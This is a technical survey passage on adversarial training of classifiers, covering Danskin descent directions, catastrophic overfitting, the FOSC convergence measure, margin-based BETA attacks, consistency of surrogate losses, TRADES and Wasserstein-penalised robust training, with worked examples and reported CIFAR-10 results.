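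More troubling are cases in which a descent direction exists and the single gradient misses it. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published a counterexample to the corollary and showed that the worst-case loss can rise whatever the learning rate. A small example of the same kind has two parameters and two perturbations of one image, A and B, with losses

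$$\ell_A=1+2\theta_1+\theta_2,\qquad \ell_B=1-\theta_1+\theta_2$$

near θ = (0, 0), where both equal 1 and every other perturbation has a lower loss. The gradients are (2, 1) for A and (−1, 1) for B. A step of size t against A's gradient changes A's loss to 1 − 5t and B's to 1 + t, so the worst-case loss rises by t. A step against B's gradient changes B's loss to 1 − 2t and A's to 1 + t, which is the same increase. Lowering θ₂ alone would reduce both losses.

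Exact ties between perturbations are rare, but near ties cause a similar problem. If B's loss starts at 0.95 instead of 1, a step against A's gradient helps only when t is below 0.05. With a larger step, B's loss rises above A's original loss.

Near ties between local maxima seem to be common. For each image, Mądry and colleagues found local maxima with nearly equal losses that lie about as far apart as random points in the ball, at angles close to 90°. Cevher plots the same pattern in the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, where PGD runs from different starts end at clearly separate perturbations with similar losses.

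### Combining several maximisers

The remedy of Latorre and colleagues is *Danskin's Descent Direction* (DDi). It collects several strong perturbations, computes the parameter gradient at each, and looks for the shortest vector among all weighted averages of those gradients:

$$v=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m g_m,\qquad \alpha_m\ge0,\quad \sum_m\alpha_m=1,\quad \|v\|\ \text{as small as possible}.$$

The parameters then move along −v/‖v‖. Because v is the shortest vector in the set, v·g_m ≥ ‖v‖² for every m, so this direction lowers the loss at each listed perturbation at a rate of at least ‖v‖. If v is zero, no direction lowers all of these losses at once. The guarantee covers only the listed perturbations, so the loss can still rise at a maximiser that the attack missed.

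In the example, a weight of 1/3 on A and 2/3 on B gives v = (0, 1), the direction that reduces both losses. The table compares this direction with ordinary training, which uses one gradient at a time and starts with A's. Both use a step size of 0.1.

| Steps taken | Worst-case loss, one gradient | Worst-case loss, combined gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
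| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After the first step, B is the only maximiser, so ordinary single-gradient training uses B's gradient twice. One step against A and two against B add up to three steps against v, so the two methods reach the same parameters, although single-gradient training takes a less direct path.

This may be why the error in the corollary has caused so few visible problems. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that DDi was more stable than PGD and raised robustness faster early in training. Those networks used smooth activation functions and no *batch normalisation*, a standard layer that rescales signals using the statistics of each batch. With the usual choices, ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still gave better results, which Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain. Cevher, a co-author, says in the lecture course that the lack of descent does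 not seem to matter in practice.

The convex case gives a partial explanation. When the loss is convex in the parameters, the gradient at any one maximiser is a subgradient of φ, and subgradient steps of suitably shrinking size converge to the minimum even though individual steps may raise the objective. Neural network losses are not convex in the parameters, so the result is only suggestive for them.

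DDi has also produced misleading gains. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) used it to train the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used three perturbations per example and three PGD steps for each. Under an attack that changes individual words, accuracy was 61.07%, compared with 20.42% after ordinary training.

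Most of that difference was an artefact. Dividing by ‖v‖ had raised the model's average confidence to 99.97%, which left hardly any signal for the attack to use. Raina and colleagues rescaled the class scores to bring confidence down to a sensible level, ran the attack on the rescaled model and tested the resulting texts on the original one. Accuracy fell to 23.08%, below the 26.70% of a model trained with plain PGD.

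Their further tests suggest that the quality of each perturbation matters more than the number of perturbations. With three perturbations, increasing the number of PGD steps from three to five raised the corrected accuracy from 23.08% to 31.08%. With five steps, increasing the number of perturbations from three to five lowered it to 28.08%. Results varied by several points between runs, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

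### Catastrophic overfitting

Training against FGSM alone can fail completely. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023), which proposes separate objectives for attacker and defender, includes an FGSM-trained network in its CIFAR-10 comparison. The paper reports the network's accuracy at the end of training and at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data. APGD in the table is AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its own step size.

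| Test | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed images | 81.96% | 75.43% |
| FGSM | 94.26% | 94.22% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 42.64% | 1.49% |
| APGD | 41.56% | 0.00% |

This collapse is called *catastrophic overfitting*. Accuracy under the training attack hardly changed while true robustness disappeared, so anyone monitoring only the surrogate would have missed it. As with model B in the previous section, the lower bound is low because the gap is large.

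The network was also more accurate on FGSM images than on unperturbed ones, which should not happen if the perturbations make images harder to classify. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their larger FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network, which scored 90.3% on unperturbed images, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. They attribute the higher accuracy under FGSM to *label leaking*. FGSM computes the perturbation using the correct label, and it produces such a restricted set of perturbations that a network can overfit to them.

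Another of their tests shows that the weakness was in the attack. When they computed the FGSM perturbations on a separate, normally trained network, the same FGSM-trained network scored only 53.7%. So single-step perturbations could still do serious damage if they did not come from the network's own gradients.

A one-dimensional example shows how a surrogate can fall while the robust objective rises. Let δ be the perturbation as a fraction of ε, between −1 and 1, and compare two models with losses

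$$f_E(\delta)=2+\delta,\qquad f_F(\delta)=2+1.5\sin(\pi\delta).$$

Both slopes are positive at δ = 0, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1 for both models. For model E it finds a loss of 3, which is the true maximum. For model F it finds a loss of 2, no higher than at the unperturbed input, because it has jumped over a peak of 3.5 at δ = 0.5. Going from E to F lowers the surrogate from 3 to 2 but raises the worst-case loss from 3 to 3.5. PGD with a step size of 0.25 reaches F's peak in two steps.

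The training update treats each perturbed input as fixed and lowers the loss there, so no term directly rewards a weak attack. But FGSM moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient by exactly ε, so the training points lie at the corners of the ball and the interior gets no direct training. The loss can curve upwards between the input and the corner without affecting the loss measured in training. Mądry and colleagues note that for smaller ε the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same perturbations as PGD.

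The usual repairs follow from this account:

- **More steps.** A network of the same design that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, against 0.0% after FGSM training. The cost is several gradient computations per example instead of one.
- **Early stopping.** Periodic tests with PGD reveal the collapse, and training can return to an earlier checkpoint. In the table from Robey and colleagues, this is the difference between 42.64% and 1.49%. It does not prevent the collapse, and it throws away whatever later training might have added.
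- **A random start.** Moving to a random point before the single step spreads the training points through the ball. For model F, a full-length step from a random start lands between δ = 0.5 and δ = 1 about a quarter of the time, and there it finds losses of up to 3.5.
- **A penalty on curvature.** Training can penalise disagreement between the input gradients at x and at a random point nearby. Model F would incur a large penalty, since its slope changes sign inside the ball, and model E none. The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which uses up part of the time that FGSM saves.

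Adding a random start to a single-step attack does not reliably reveal the problem. When Mądry and colleagues added a small random perturbation before the single step, their collapsed network still scored 95.0%, and only a multi-step attack exposed the failure.

### When precision matters

Training would be easier to manage with a measure of how well each attack has done. Comparing losses is a poor guide, because a low loss can mean either a robust model or a failed search. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the *first-order stationary condition* (FOSC). At a perturbed input x′ it is

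$$c(x')=\max_{z\in B_\epsilon(x)}(z-x')\cdot\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y)=\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1-(x'-x)\cdot\nabla_x\ell,$$

where the gradient on the right is also taken at x′ and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. FOSC is the largest further increase in loss that a straight-line approximation at x′ predicts anywhere in the ball. It is never negative, and it is zero if the gradient vanishes or if x′ already sits at the corner to which the gradient points.

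In the logistic regression from the first section, with ε = 0.3, FOSC is 0.28 at the original input, 0.14 after one PGD step and 0 at the true maximum. FOSC is not an upper bound on how much the loss can still rise here, because the logistic loss is convex in the input. At the original input the loss can rise by 0.37, more than the FOSC of 0.28. FOSC would be an upper bound if the loss were concave in the input.

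FOSC detects the failure in model F. It is about 9.4 at δ = 1, where FGSM stops, and zero at the peak. It cannot detect a search that stalls because the network is overconfident, since the gradient is then close to zero at every point the search visits. A value of zero also doesn't distinguish a low local maximum from a high one.

Wang and colleagues tested the measure on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer convolutional network trained with ten-step PGD. They sorted perturbed test images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, and the relation was roughly linear. They then trained networks with different PGD step sizes. The final models differed in robustness and FOSC, but the distributions of training loss were almost identical. Using 40 steps instead of 10, at a step size of ε/6, brought little or no gain.

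They also tracked FOSC over 120 epochs of training. It was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, and they interpreted this as a sign that well-converged perturbations are easy to find early and that the network overfits to them. This interpretation may be wrong, because FOSC is proportional to the size of the gradient and would also be low for a network whose loss is still fairly flat.

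In a more direct experiment that supports their conclusion, Wang and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM for only the first 20 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and PGD converged better on it late in training. The share of perturbations with FOSC below 0.1 rose from under 30% to over 35%.

Twenty epochs of FGSM therefore helped, although using FGSM for the whole run can leave a model with no robustness. The two results are compatible because the additive guarantee for lower bounds depends only on the gap at the parameters that training returns. Late in training, the parameters are close to their final values, so an error in the inner maximisation directly affects the result. This explains why early precision is unnecessary, but not why it would be harmful. Wang and colleagues' explanation, overfitting, remains a hypothesis.

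Their training method turns the finding into a schedule. At epoch t, PGD stops working on an example once its FOSC falls to

$$c_t=\max\!\left(c_{\max}-\frac{t\,c_{\max}}{T'},\,0\right),$$

where c_max is a typical value for a weak attack such as FGSM and T′ is slightly less than the total number of epochs. If c_max = 0.5 and T′ = 100, the threshold is 0.3 at epoch 40 and zero from epoch 100 onwards. Easy examples stop after a few steps early on, which also saves computation. Once the threshold reaches zero, almost every example uses the full number of steps, and the limit on precision is again the number of steps that training can afford.

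## Training on cross-entropy when the goal is fewer errors

Users want few errors, but both the attack and the training update use cross-entropy instead. This second substitution would remain even if the attack's search always found the exact worst-case loss. Robey and colleagues argue that it is legitimate for the model, which minimises the loss, but a mistake for the attacker, which maximises it.

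Up to a constant factor, cross-entropy is an upper bound on classification error, so lowering it far enough forces the error down. Raising it doesn't guarantee more errors, because cross-entropy can rise while the error stays at zero. They therefore argue that an attacker needs to maximize a lower bound on the error, or the error itself.

### High loss without an error

Suppose a ten-class network is given two perturbations of the same image, A and B. Under A, it gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Under B, it gives the correct class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51 and the rest zero. The network classifies A correctly, with a loss of −ln 0.11 = 2.21, and misclassifies B, with a loss of −ln 0.49 = 0.71. An attacker that maximises cross-entropy picks A because its loss is higher, even though only B causes an error.

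This example, from Robey and colleagues, is close to the most extreme possible with ten classes. If the correct class has the highest of K probabilities, that probability is above 1/K and the loss is below ln K, or 2.30 for ten classes. An error requires a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69. A loss between 0.69 and 2.30 can therefore come from a correct or an incorrect prediction. With a thousand classes, this range extends to 6.91.

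With two classes, the range disappears. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that two-class loss is always highest where the correct class's lead is smallest, so a cross-entropy attacker that finds the exact maximum also finds an error if there is one.

With three classes, the mismatch between cross-entropy and errors can appear even in a linear classifier. Robey and colleagues give an example with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), its correct class is the first, and an attacker can move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Within that range, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the loss is 0.97, but the classifier is still correct. At (0.57, −0.43), the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, but the loss is only 0.92.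 Cross-entropy rises when either wrong class gains on the correct one, but an error requires only one of them to overtake it.

### Attacking the margin

The repair is to give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, let

$$M_j(x')=z_j(x')-z_y(x')$$

be that class's score minus the correct class's score. If the highest value of M_j, over all wrong classes and all points in the ball, is positive, then the point that attains it is an adversarial example. If the highest value is negative, no adversarial example exists. Maximising M_j is therefore equivalent to maximising the error, and M_j has a gradient to follow.

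Robey and colleagues call the resulting attack BETA, for *Best Targeted Attack*, and training against it BETA-AT. For each training example, the procedure is:

1. For every wrong class j, run a separate gradient search for the point in the ball where M_j is highest.
2. Compare the K − 1 results and keep the point with the highest value.
3. Compute the cross-entropy at that point and update the model to reduce it.

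In the ten-class example, the highest M_j is −0.10 under A and 0.04 under B, so BETA picks B. Robey and colleagues call this a *non-zero-sum* game because the attacker maximises one quantity and the model minimises another.

The equivalence holds only at the exact maximum. Like PGD, BETA can stop at a poor local maximum or miss a narrow spike.

A smoothed variant trains on all K − 1 perturbations, with weights that grow exponentially with M_j. Its objective, (1/μ) ln Σ exp(μM_j), is an upper bound on the highest M_j and can exceed it by as much as ln(K − 1)/μ, so it can be positive when no adversarial example exists. Robey and colleagues mistakenly present it as a lower bound, which would preserve the guarantee.

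The networks used to test BETA-AT were ResNet-18s, a standard image architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy under any of the test attacks (FGSM, PGD with two different step counts, BETA and APGD), because accuracy under a single attack can overstate robustness but never understate it.

| Training | Unperturbed, best checkpoint | Unperturbed, last | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last |
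|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 83.21% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.02% | 86.67% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37% | 85.30% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11% | 81.72% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps each, BETA-AT leads PGD training by 0.7 points at the best checkpoint and by 4.7 at the last. PGD training leads to *robust overfitting*, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, whereas with BETA-AT it hardly declines.

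Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the cross-entropy attacker, but that explanation looks incomplete. The PGD-trained network that Yin and colleagues cite withstood attack on nearly all its training images but on less than half of the test images. Training on cross-entropy therefore made the network robust on the training data, but that robustness did not generalize to new images. BETA-AT may help for some other reason, such as fitting the training set more slowly.

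With ten classes, BETA also has to compute nine gradients per step, compared with one for PGD. Stopping PGD training early gives nearly the same robustness with much less computation.

BETA does better as a test of trained models. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps and a single start gave accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's, in about a fifth of the time. But AutoAttack includes an attack that targets each wrong class using score differences, and with the same settings that attack alone matched or beat BETA on all nine models. This result supports the argument about what an attacker should maximise, but it shows little advantage for BETA in particular.

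### What cross-entropy still guarantees

Robey and colleagues write that the usual substitution "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This is too strong. Every error has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so at any point in the ball the error (0 or 1) is at most the loss divided by ln 2. Taking the maximum over the ball and averaging over the data gives

$$\text{robust error}(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{R(\theta)}{\ln 2}.$$

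The bound holds for any number of classes. If the robust objective R is 0.2, at most 29% of examples have an adversarial perturbation, and if training drives R to zero, the robust error also goes to zero. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) likewise treats the worst-case surrogate as an upper bound on robust error, though possibly a loose one. When R is above 0.69, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. In the ten-class example, the bound is 3.18 for an image whose robust error is 1.

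The network may classify the point of highest cross-entropy correctly and still fail elsewhere in the ball, so counting errors at those points can understate the robust error even if the search is perfect. The bound also requires the exact maximum of the cross-entropy. The loss that PGD or FGSM finds, divided by ln 2, is not guaranteed to bound the robust error, as the collapse of FGSM-trained networks demonstrates.

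The same reasoning shows what BETA gains. Let B(θ) be the average cross-entropy at the exact maximiser of the margin. Then

$$\ln 2\,\times\,\text{robust error}(\theta)\;\le\;B(\theta)\;\le\;R(\theta).$$

The left inequality holds because the point that maximises the margin is misclassified whenever any point in the ball is. The right one holds because R uses the highest loss in the ball. BETA's ideal objective is therefore a lower-bound surrogate for the robust objective, and it tightens the upper bound that the robust objective already gave on the robust error. In the ten-class example, the bound falls from 3.18 to 1.03.

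Neither bound ensures that training picks the model with the fewest errors. Suppose a ten-class model G has a worst-case loss of 0.6 on every example, while model H has 0.05 on 95% of examples and 5 on the other 5%. G has no robust errors, since 0.6 is below ln 2. H has robust errors on the other 5%, since 5 is above ln 10. But R is 0.6 for G and 0.30 for H, so minimising R selects H.

### Consistency and calibration

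A richer set of models might contain one that does better than H on both measures, which raises the question of whether driving the surrogate to its lowest possible value also drives the robust error to its lowest. A loss is *consistent* if this holds under every data distribution. *Calibration* is the same property at a single input, where the label is +1 with probability q and −1 otherwise. A loss is calibrated if a nearly optimal expected loss at that input guarantees a nearly optimal expected error there.

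The theory mostly concerns two-class problems, where a classifier assigns each input a score f(x) and predicts the score's sign. The loss is a decreasing function φ of yf(x), the score multiplied by the label. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, φ(s) = ln(1 + e^−s). Without an attacker, a convex φ is consistent exactly when its slope at zero is negative. The logistic loss meets this condition, with a slope of −1/2.

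With an attacker it fails, as does every other convex loss. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, showed that no convex loss of this kind can be consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, then found the exact condition. Training on the worst-case value of φ is consistent if and only if

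$$\inf_s\ \tfrac12\big(\phi(s)+\phi(-s)\big)\;<\;\phi(0).$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss at an input whose two labels are equally likely, and the right side is the loss of a zero score. The condition requires some other score to have a lower expected loss than zero does. A convex loss cannot satisfy it, because the average of a convex function at s and −s is never below its value at 0. For the logistic loss, this average is 0.69 at s = 0 and 0.81 at s = 1.

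Without an attacker, a score of zero is harmless at an input where both classes are equally likely, since any prediction there is wrong half the time. An attacker can exploit it, because a tiny change in the score flips the prediction. Frank and Niles-Weed construct an extreme case in which both classes have the same uniform distribution on a ball of radius r, and the attacker can move any point by up to 2r, far enough to reach any other point in the ball. A score of zero everywhere, which counts as a prediction of −1, has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. Now let the score be 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves positive examples off the centre and negative examples onto it, so the robust error is 1 for every n. But the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n), which tends to the minimum, φ(0), as n grows. For the logistic loss at n = 100, it is 0.698, against a minimum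 of 0.693.

Losses that satisfy the condition are not convex. The *ρ-margin loss* is 1 for negative scores, falls linearly to 0 at s = ρ and is 0 for all higher scores. When an input's two labels are equally likely, the expected loss is 1 at s = 0 and 1/2 at s = ρ, so its minimisers lie away from zero. A sigmoid loss shifted to the right also satisfies the condition, which confirms a conjecture by Meunier and colleagues.

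These results allow any measurable function as a classifier, and they change when the class is restricted. In the corrected version of their paper, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, study linear models with weights of length 1 and Euclidean perturbations of length up to γ. Such a model withstands the attack only if yf(x) exceeds γ. When q = 1/2, the expected value of a convex loss is lowest at a score of zero, which lies between −γ and γ, where the attack can succeed, so no convex loss is calibrated. This failure depends on q being near 1/2. If q always stays at least some fixed distance from 1/2, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), is calibrated. The logistic loss is calibrated only if q stays far enough from 1/2 that the score minimizing its expected value, ln(q/(1 − q)), falls outside that range. For γ = 0.1, q must be above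 0.525 or below 0.475.

Their original paper also stated that calibration guarantees consistency. Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample, and the corrected version withdraws the statement. Awasthi and colleagues also proved that, for linear models, no continuous loss of this kind is consistent under every distribution, even in its worst-case form. This is compatible with the result of Frank and Niles-Weed, whose classifiers can take any shape. Awasthi and colleagues also showed that worst-case convex losses are not calibrated for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

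They recovered consistency for calibrated losses by assuming that some model in the class has zero robust error and that the class attains the lowest surrogate loss of any function. One of their simulations shows why the second assumption matters. Each class lies on a line segment, and a linear classifier with zero robust error exists for γ = 0.1. Minimising the hinge loss gave a robust error of 7.0%, and minimising the logistic loss gave 7.6%. The ramp and sigmoid losses both gave 7.8%, although they are calibrated. A ρ-margin loss with a suitable ρ, whose minimum over the linear models is zero, gave zero robust error.

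Uncalibrated losses do not always give poor results either. When Bao and colleagues trained linear models to separate pairs of handwritten digits, the logistic loss gave robust errors of 26% to 32%, against 3% to 23% for a shifted ramp loss. But the hinge loss, also uncalibrated, came close to the ramp loss on most pairs.

### How often convex losses fail

The uniform-ball example is unusual, and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) examines which distributions make convex losses fail. For data with a probability density, Frank (2025) shows in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that a loss such as the logistic is consistent on a given distribution exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that do not affect its robust error. An equivalent condition is that, under some optimal attack,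 the points where both labels are equally likely have total probability zero. In the uniform-ball example, an optimal attack can leave every point where it is, and both labels are then equally likely everywhere.

Frank also shows how fast the robust error falls. If some classifier has zero robust error, then

$$\text{robust error}(f)\;\le\;\frac{R_\phi(f)-\inf R_\phi}{\phi(0)},$$

where R_φ is the average worst-case value of φ. For the logistic loss, φ(0) is ln 2 and the infimum is zero, so this is the earlier bound again. With noisy labels the guarantee weakens. In ordinary classification, if q stays at least 0.4 away from 1/2, the excess error is at most 2.7 times the excess logistic loss. If q comes within 0.1 of 1/2, the factor is about 50. Frank proves that linear bounds of this kind carry over to adversarial training, with the noise measured after an optimal attack. There are also linear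 bounds for every loss that meets the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed.

The favourable case is plausible for images. If no two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, some function classifies every perturbed image correctly, and driving cross-entropy to zero would eliminate robust errors. Trained networks are far from that limit on new data. A test robust error of 55%, typical of the networks in the table above, implies a robust objective of at least 0.38. At such values, consistency does not guarantee that the model with lower cross-entropy has fewer errors.

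### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts before choosing a surrogate:

$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

The *natural error* is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model misclassifies. The *boundary error* is the share of examples that the model classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the decision boundary.

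Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can increase the other. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. The classifier that follows the stripes has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 1, because every input is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a natural error of 1/2 and a boundary error of 0, so its robust error is 1/2, which is the lowest possible.

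Their method, TRADES, which some federated systems run on each client, rests on a bound for two classes. Let E* be the lowest natural error of any classifier, Φ(f) the average of φ on unperturbed inputs, and Φ* its minimum. If φ is calibrated in the ordinary sense and φ(0) ≥ 1, then for any λ > 0,

$$\text{robust error}(f)-E^*\;\le\;\psi^{-1}\big(\Phi(f)-\Phi^*\big)+\mathbb E\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(x')f(x)}{\lambda}\right).$$

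The first term bounds the excess natural error, which follows from the standard theory. The function ψ depends on the loss, and for the hinge loss ψ(t) = t. The second term bounds the boundary error. If a perturbation crosses the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, so φ is at least φ(0), which is at least 1. The logistic loss satisfies φ(0) ≥ 1 if its logarithm is in base 2, which is the same as dividing by ln 2 as before.

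The bound compares the model with the lowest natural error, not the lowest robust error. In the striped example, the left side is at least 1/2 for every classifier, so a large value need not mean that training went badly. Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is tight, meaning that some distribution, classifier and λ bring the two sides arbitrarily close. They also trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 3s and found that the two sides differed by less than 0.007. That task is easy, with about 99.4% robust accuracy. They also estimated the maximum with PGD, so the true right side may be higher.

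For many classes, TRADES minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathcal L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\mathcal L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\Big],$$

where the first term is the usual cross-entropy and the second is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions at x and x′. The attacker looks for the largest change in the prediction, whatever the label. It has to start from a slightly shifted input, because the second term has zero gradient at x itself. This objective drops ψ⁻¹, moves λ outside the loss and replaces the two-class loss, and Zhang and colleagues call the extension heuristic. The theorem therefore motivates the algorithm but does not cover it, even before PGD replaces the exact maximum.

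The weight 1/λ directly controls the trade-off between robust and natural accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and natural accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues, but its natural accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

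The advantage was less clear when Robey and colleagues compared TRADES with PGD training on ResNet-18. At the best checkpoints, TRADES was 1.1 points more accurate under ten-step PGD but 1.0 point less accurate under APGD. TRADES also overfitted, losing 5.5 points under ten-step PGD between its best and last checkpoints, even though its attacker does not maximise cross-entropy against the true label.

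## Replacing the maximum with a penalty, an average or a quantile

Training can avoid searching for the worst perturbation by replacing the maximum with a penalty on distance from the original input, an average that favours high losses, or a quantile that ignores a small share of perturbations. These are easier to compute. Each has a parameter that controls how strict it is, and the settings that are easy to compute often give an objective far from the worst case.

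### Charging the attacker for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the attacker move an input anywhere but subtract a cost that grows with distance. The penalised loss on an example is

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;x,y)=\max_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,c(x',x)\big\},$$

where c is the cost, for instance half the squared Euclidean distance, and γ is its price.

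This formula comes from a problem in which the attacker changes the whole data distribution from P₀ to some P. The attacker maximises the expected loss under P subject to W(P, P₀) ≤ r, where the *Wasserstein distance* W(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of moving the probability in P₀ to form P. Because r limits only the average cost, an attacker with 100 images may leave 99 alone and, if the cost is squared distance, move the last one ten times as far as if all 100 moved equally.

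The *Lagrangian* form replaces the limit with the price γ, so the attacker maximises E_P[ℓ] − γW(P, P₀). Any plan for moving P₀ to P sends each x to some x′, and it contributes ℓ(x′) − γc(x′, x) to the average. The attacker can choose the best x′ for each x separately, so the maximum is exactly E[φ_γ]. Every P within the budget therefore satisfies E_P[ℓ] ≤ γW(P, P₀) + E[φ_γ], which gives

$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le r}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma r+\mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma].$$

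For continuous ℓ and c, choosing the best γ at each θ makes the two sides equal.

If each input may move by at most ε in Euclidean distance, the cost of an attack is at most ε²/2 per example. Setting r = ε²/2 therefore makes the right-hand side an upper bound on the robust objective for that ball. The term γr does not depend on θ, so minimising the average of φ_γ also minimises this upper bound. But φ_γ alone can be larger or smaller than the worst-case loss. Lowering γ to zero lets the attacker use any input, so it does not recover the maximum over the ball.

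A large γ makes the inner problem easy to solve. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction, while subtracting the penalty adds downward curvature of at least γ. If γ > L, the penalized loss is *strongly concave*, meaning it curves downwards everywhere by at least γ − L. It therefore has a single peak, and gradient ascent converges to it at a geometric rate.

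Model F, on which the fast gradient sign method failed earlier, shows the drawback of this. Its loss is 2 + 1.5 sin(πδ), where δ is the perturbation as a fraction of ε, and its curvature reaches 14.8. With a penalty of γδ²/2 and γ = 20, the penalised loss has a single peak of 2.48 at δ = 0.19, where the loss itself is 2.86. Adding back the penalty at that point gives a bound of 2.86, which equals the highest loss for perturbations up to 0.19. For the full ball, the bound is 2.48 + 10 = 12.48, although the true maximum is 3.5. Lowering γ to 14.8, the smallest value that guarantees concavity, still makes the bound exact only up to δ = 0.24.

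Sinha and colleagues also bound the loss on new data. For bounded losses and n training examples, with high probability and for every θ, γ and r at once,

$$\sup_{W(P,P_0)\le r}\mathbb E_P[\ell]\;\le\;\gamma r+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;x_i,y_i)+e_n,$$

where e_n depends on the complexity of the model class and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They concede that e_n may be too large for security-critical use. For attacks on a fixed test set, the same bound holds without e_n.

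Both bounds are valid only if the search finds the maximum in φ_γ. This can be checked when the penalised loss is strongly concave, because a point where its gradient has length g is then at most g²/(2(γ − L)) below the maximum. In the paper's experiment on handwritten digits, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the guarantee does not cover the other 2%.

### Convergence with an inexact inner search

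Strong concavity also helps the outer minimisation. It makes the maximiser unique, which rules out the ties that undermined the corollary to Danskin's theorem. φ_γ is therefore differentiable in θ, and a single perturbation gives its true gradient. This requires the loss to be smooth in both the input and the parameters, which excludes ReLU units but allows smooth alternatives.

Write F(θ) for the average of φ_γ. At each step, training samples one example, finds a perturbation whose penalised loss is within ζ of the maximum, and takes a gradient step on θ. Let L_xx be the limit on how fast the input gradient changes with the input (called L above) and L_θx the limit on how fast the parameter gradient changes with the input. L_θθ and L_xθ are the matching limits for changes in θ. If σ² bounds the variance of the gradient from one example and Δ is at least F(θ⁰) − inf F, then for γ > L_xx and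 a suitable constant step size,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\gamma-L_{xx}}\,\zeta,\qquad L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta x}L_{x\theta}}{\gamma-L_{xx}}.$$

Running four times as many steps halves the first term. The second does not depend on the number of steps T, so longer training cannot reduce it. By strong concavity, an input whose objective value is within ζ of the maximum lies within √(2ζ/(γ − L_xx)) of the maximiser. Moving the input by that distance changes the parameter gradient by at most L_θx times that distance. Squaring this bound gives the second term.

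With L_θx = 5, γ − L_xx = 10 and ζ = 0.001, the floor is 0.005, which corresponds to a gradient of length 0.07. Lowering the floor takes little extra compute, because each tenfold reduction in ζ needs a fixed number of additional ascent steps. However, both terms grow without limit as γ approaches L_xx.

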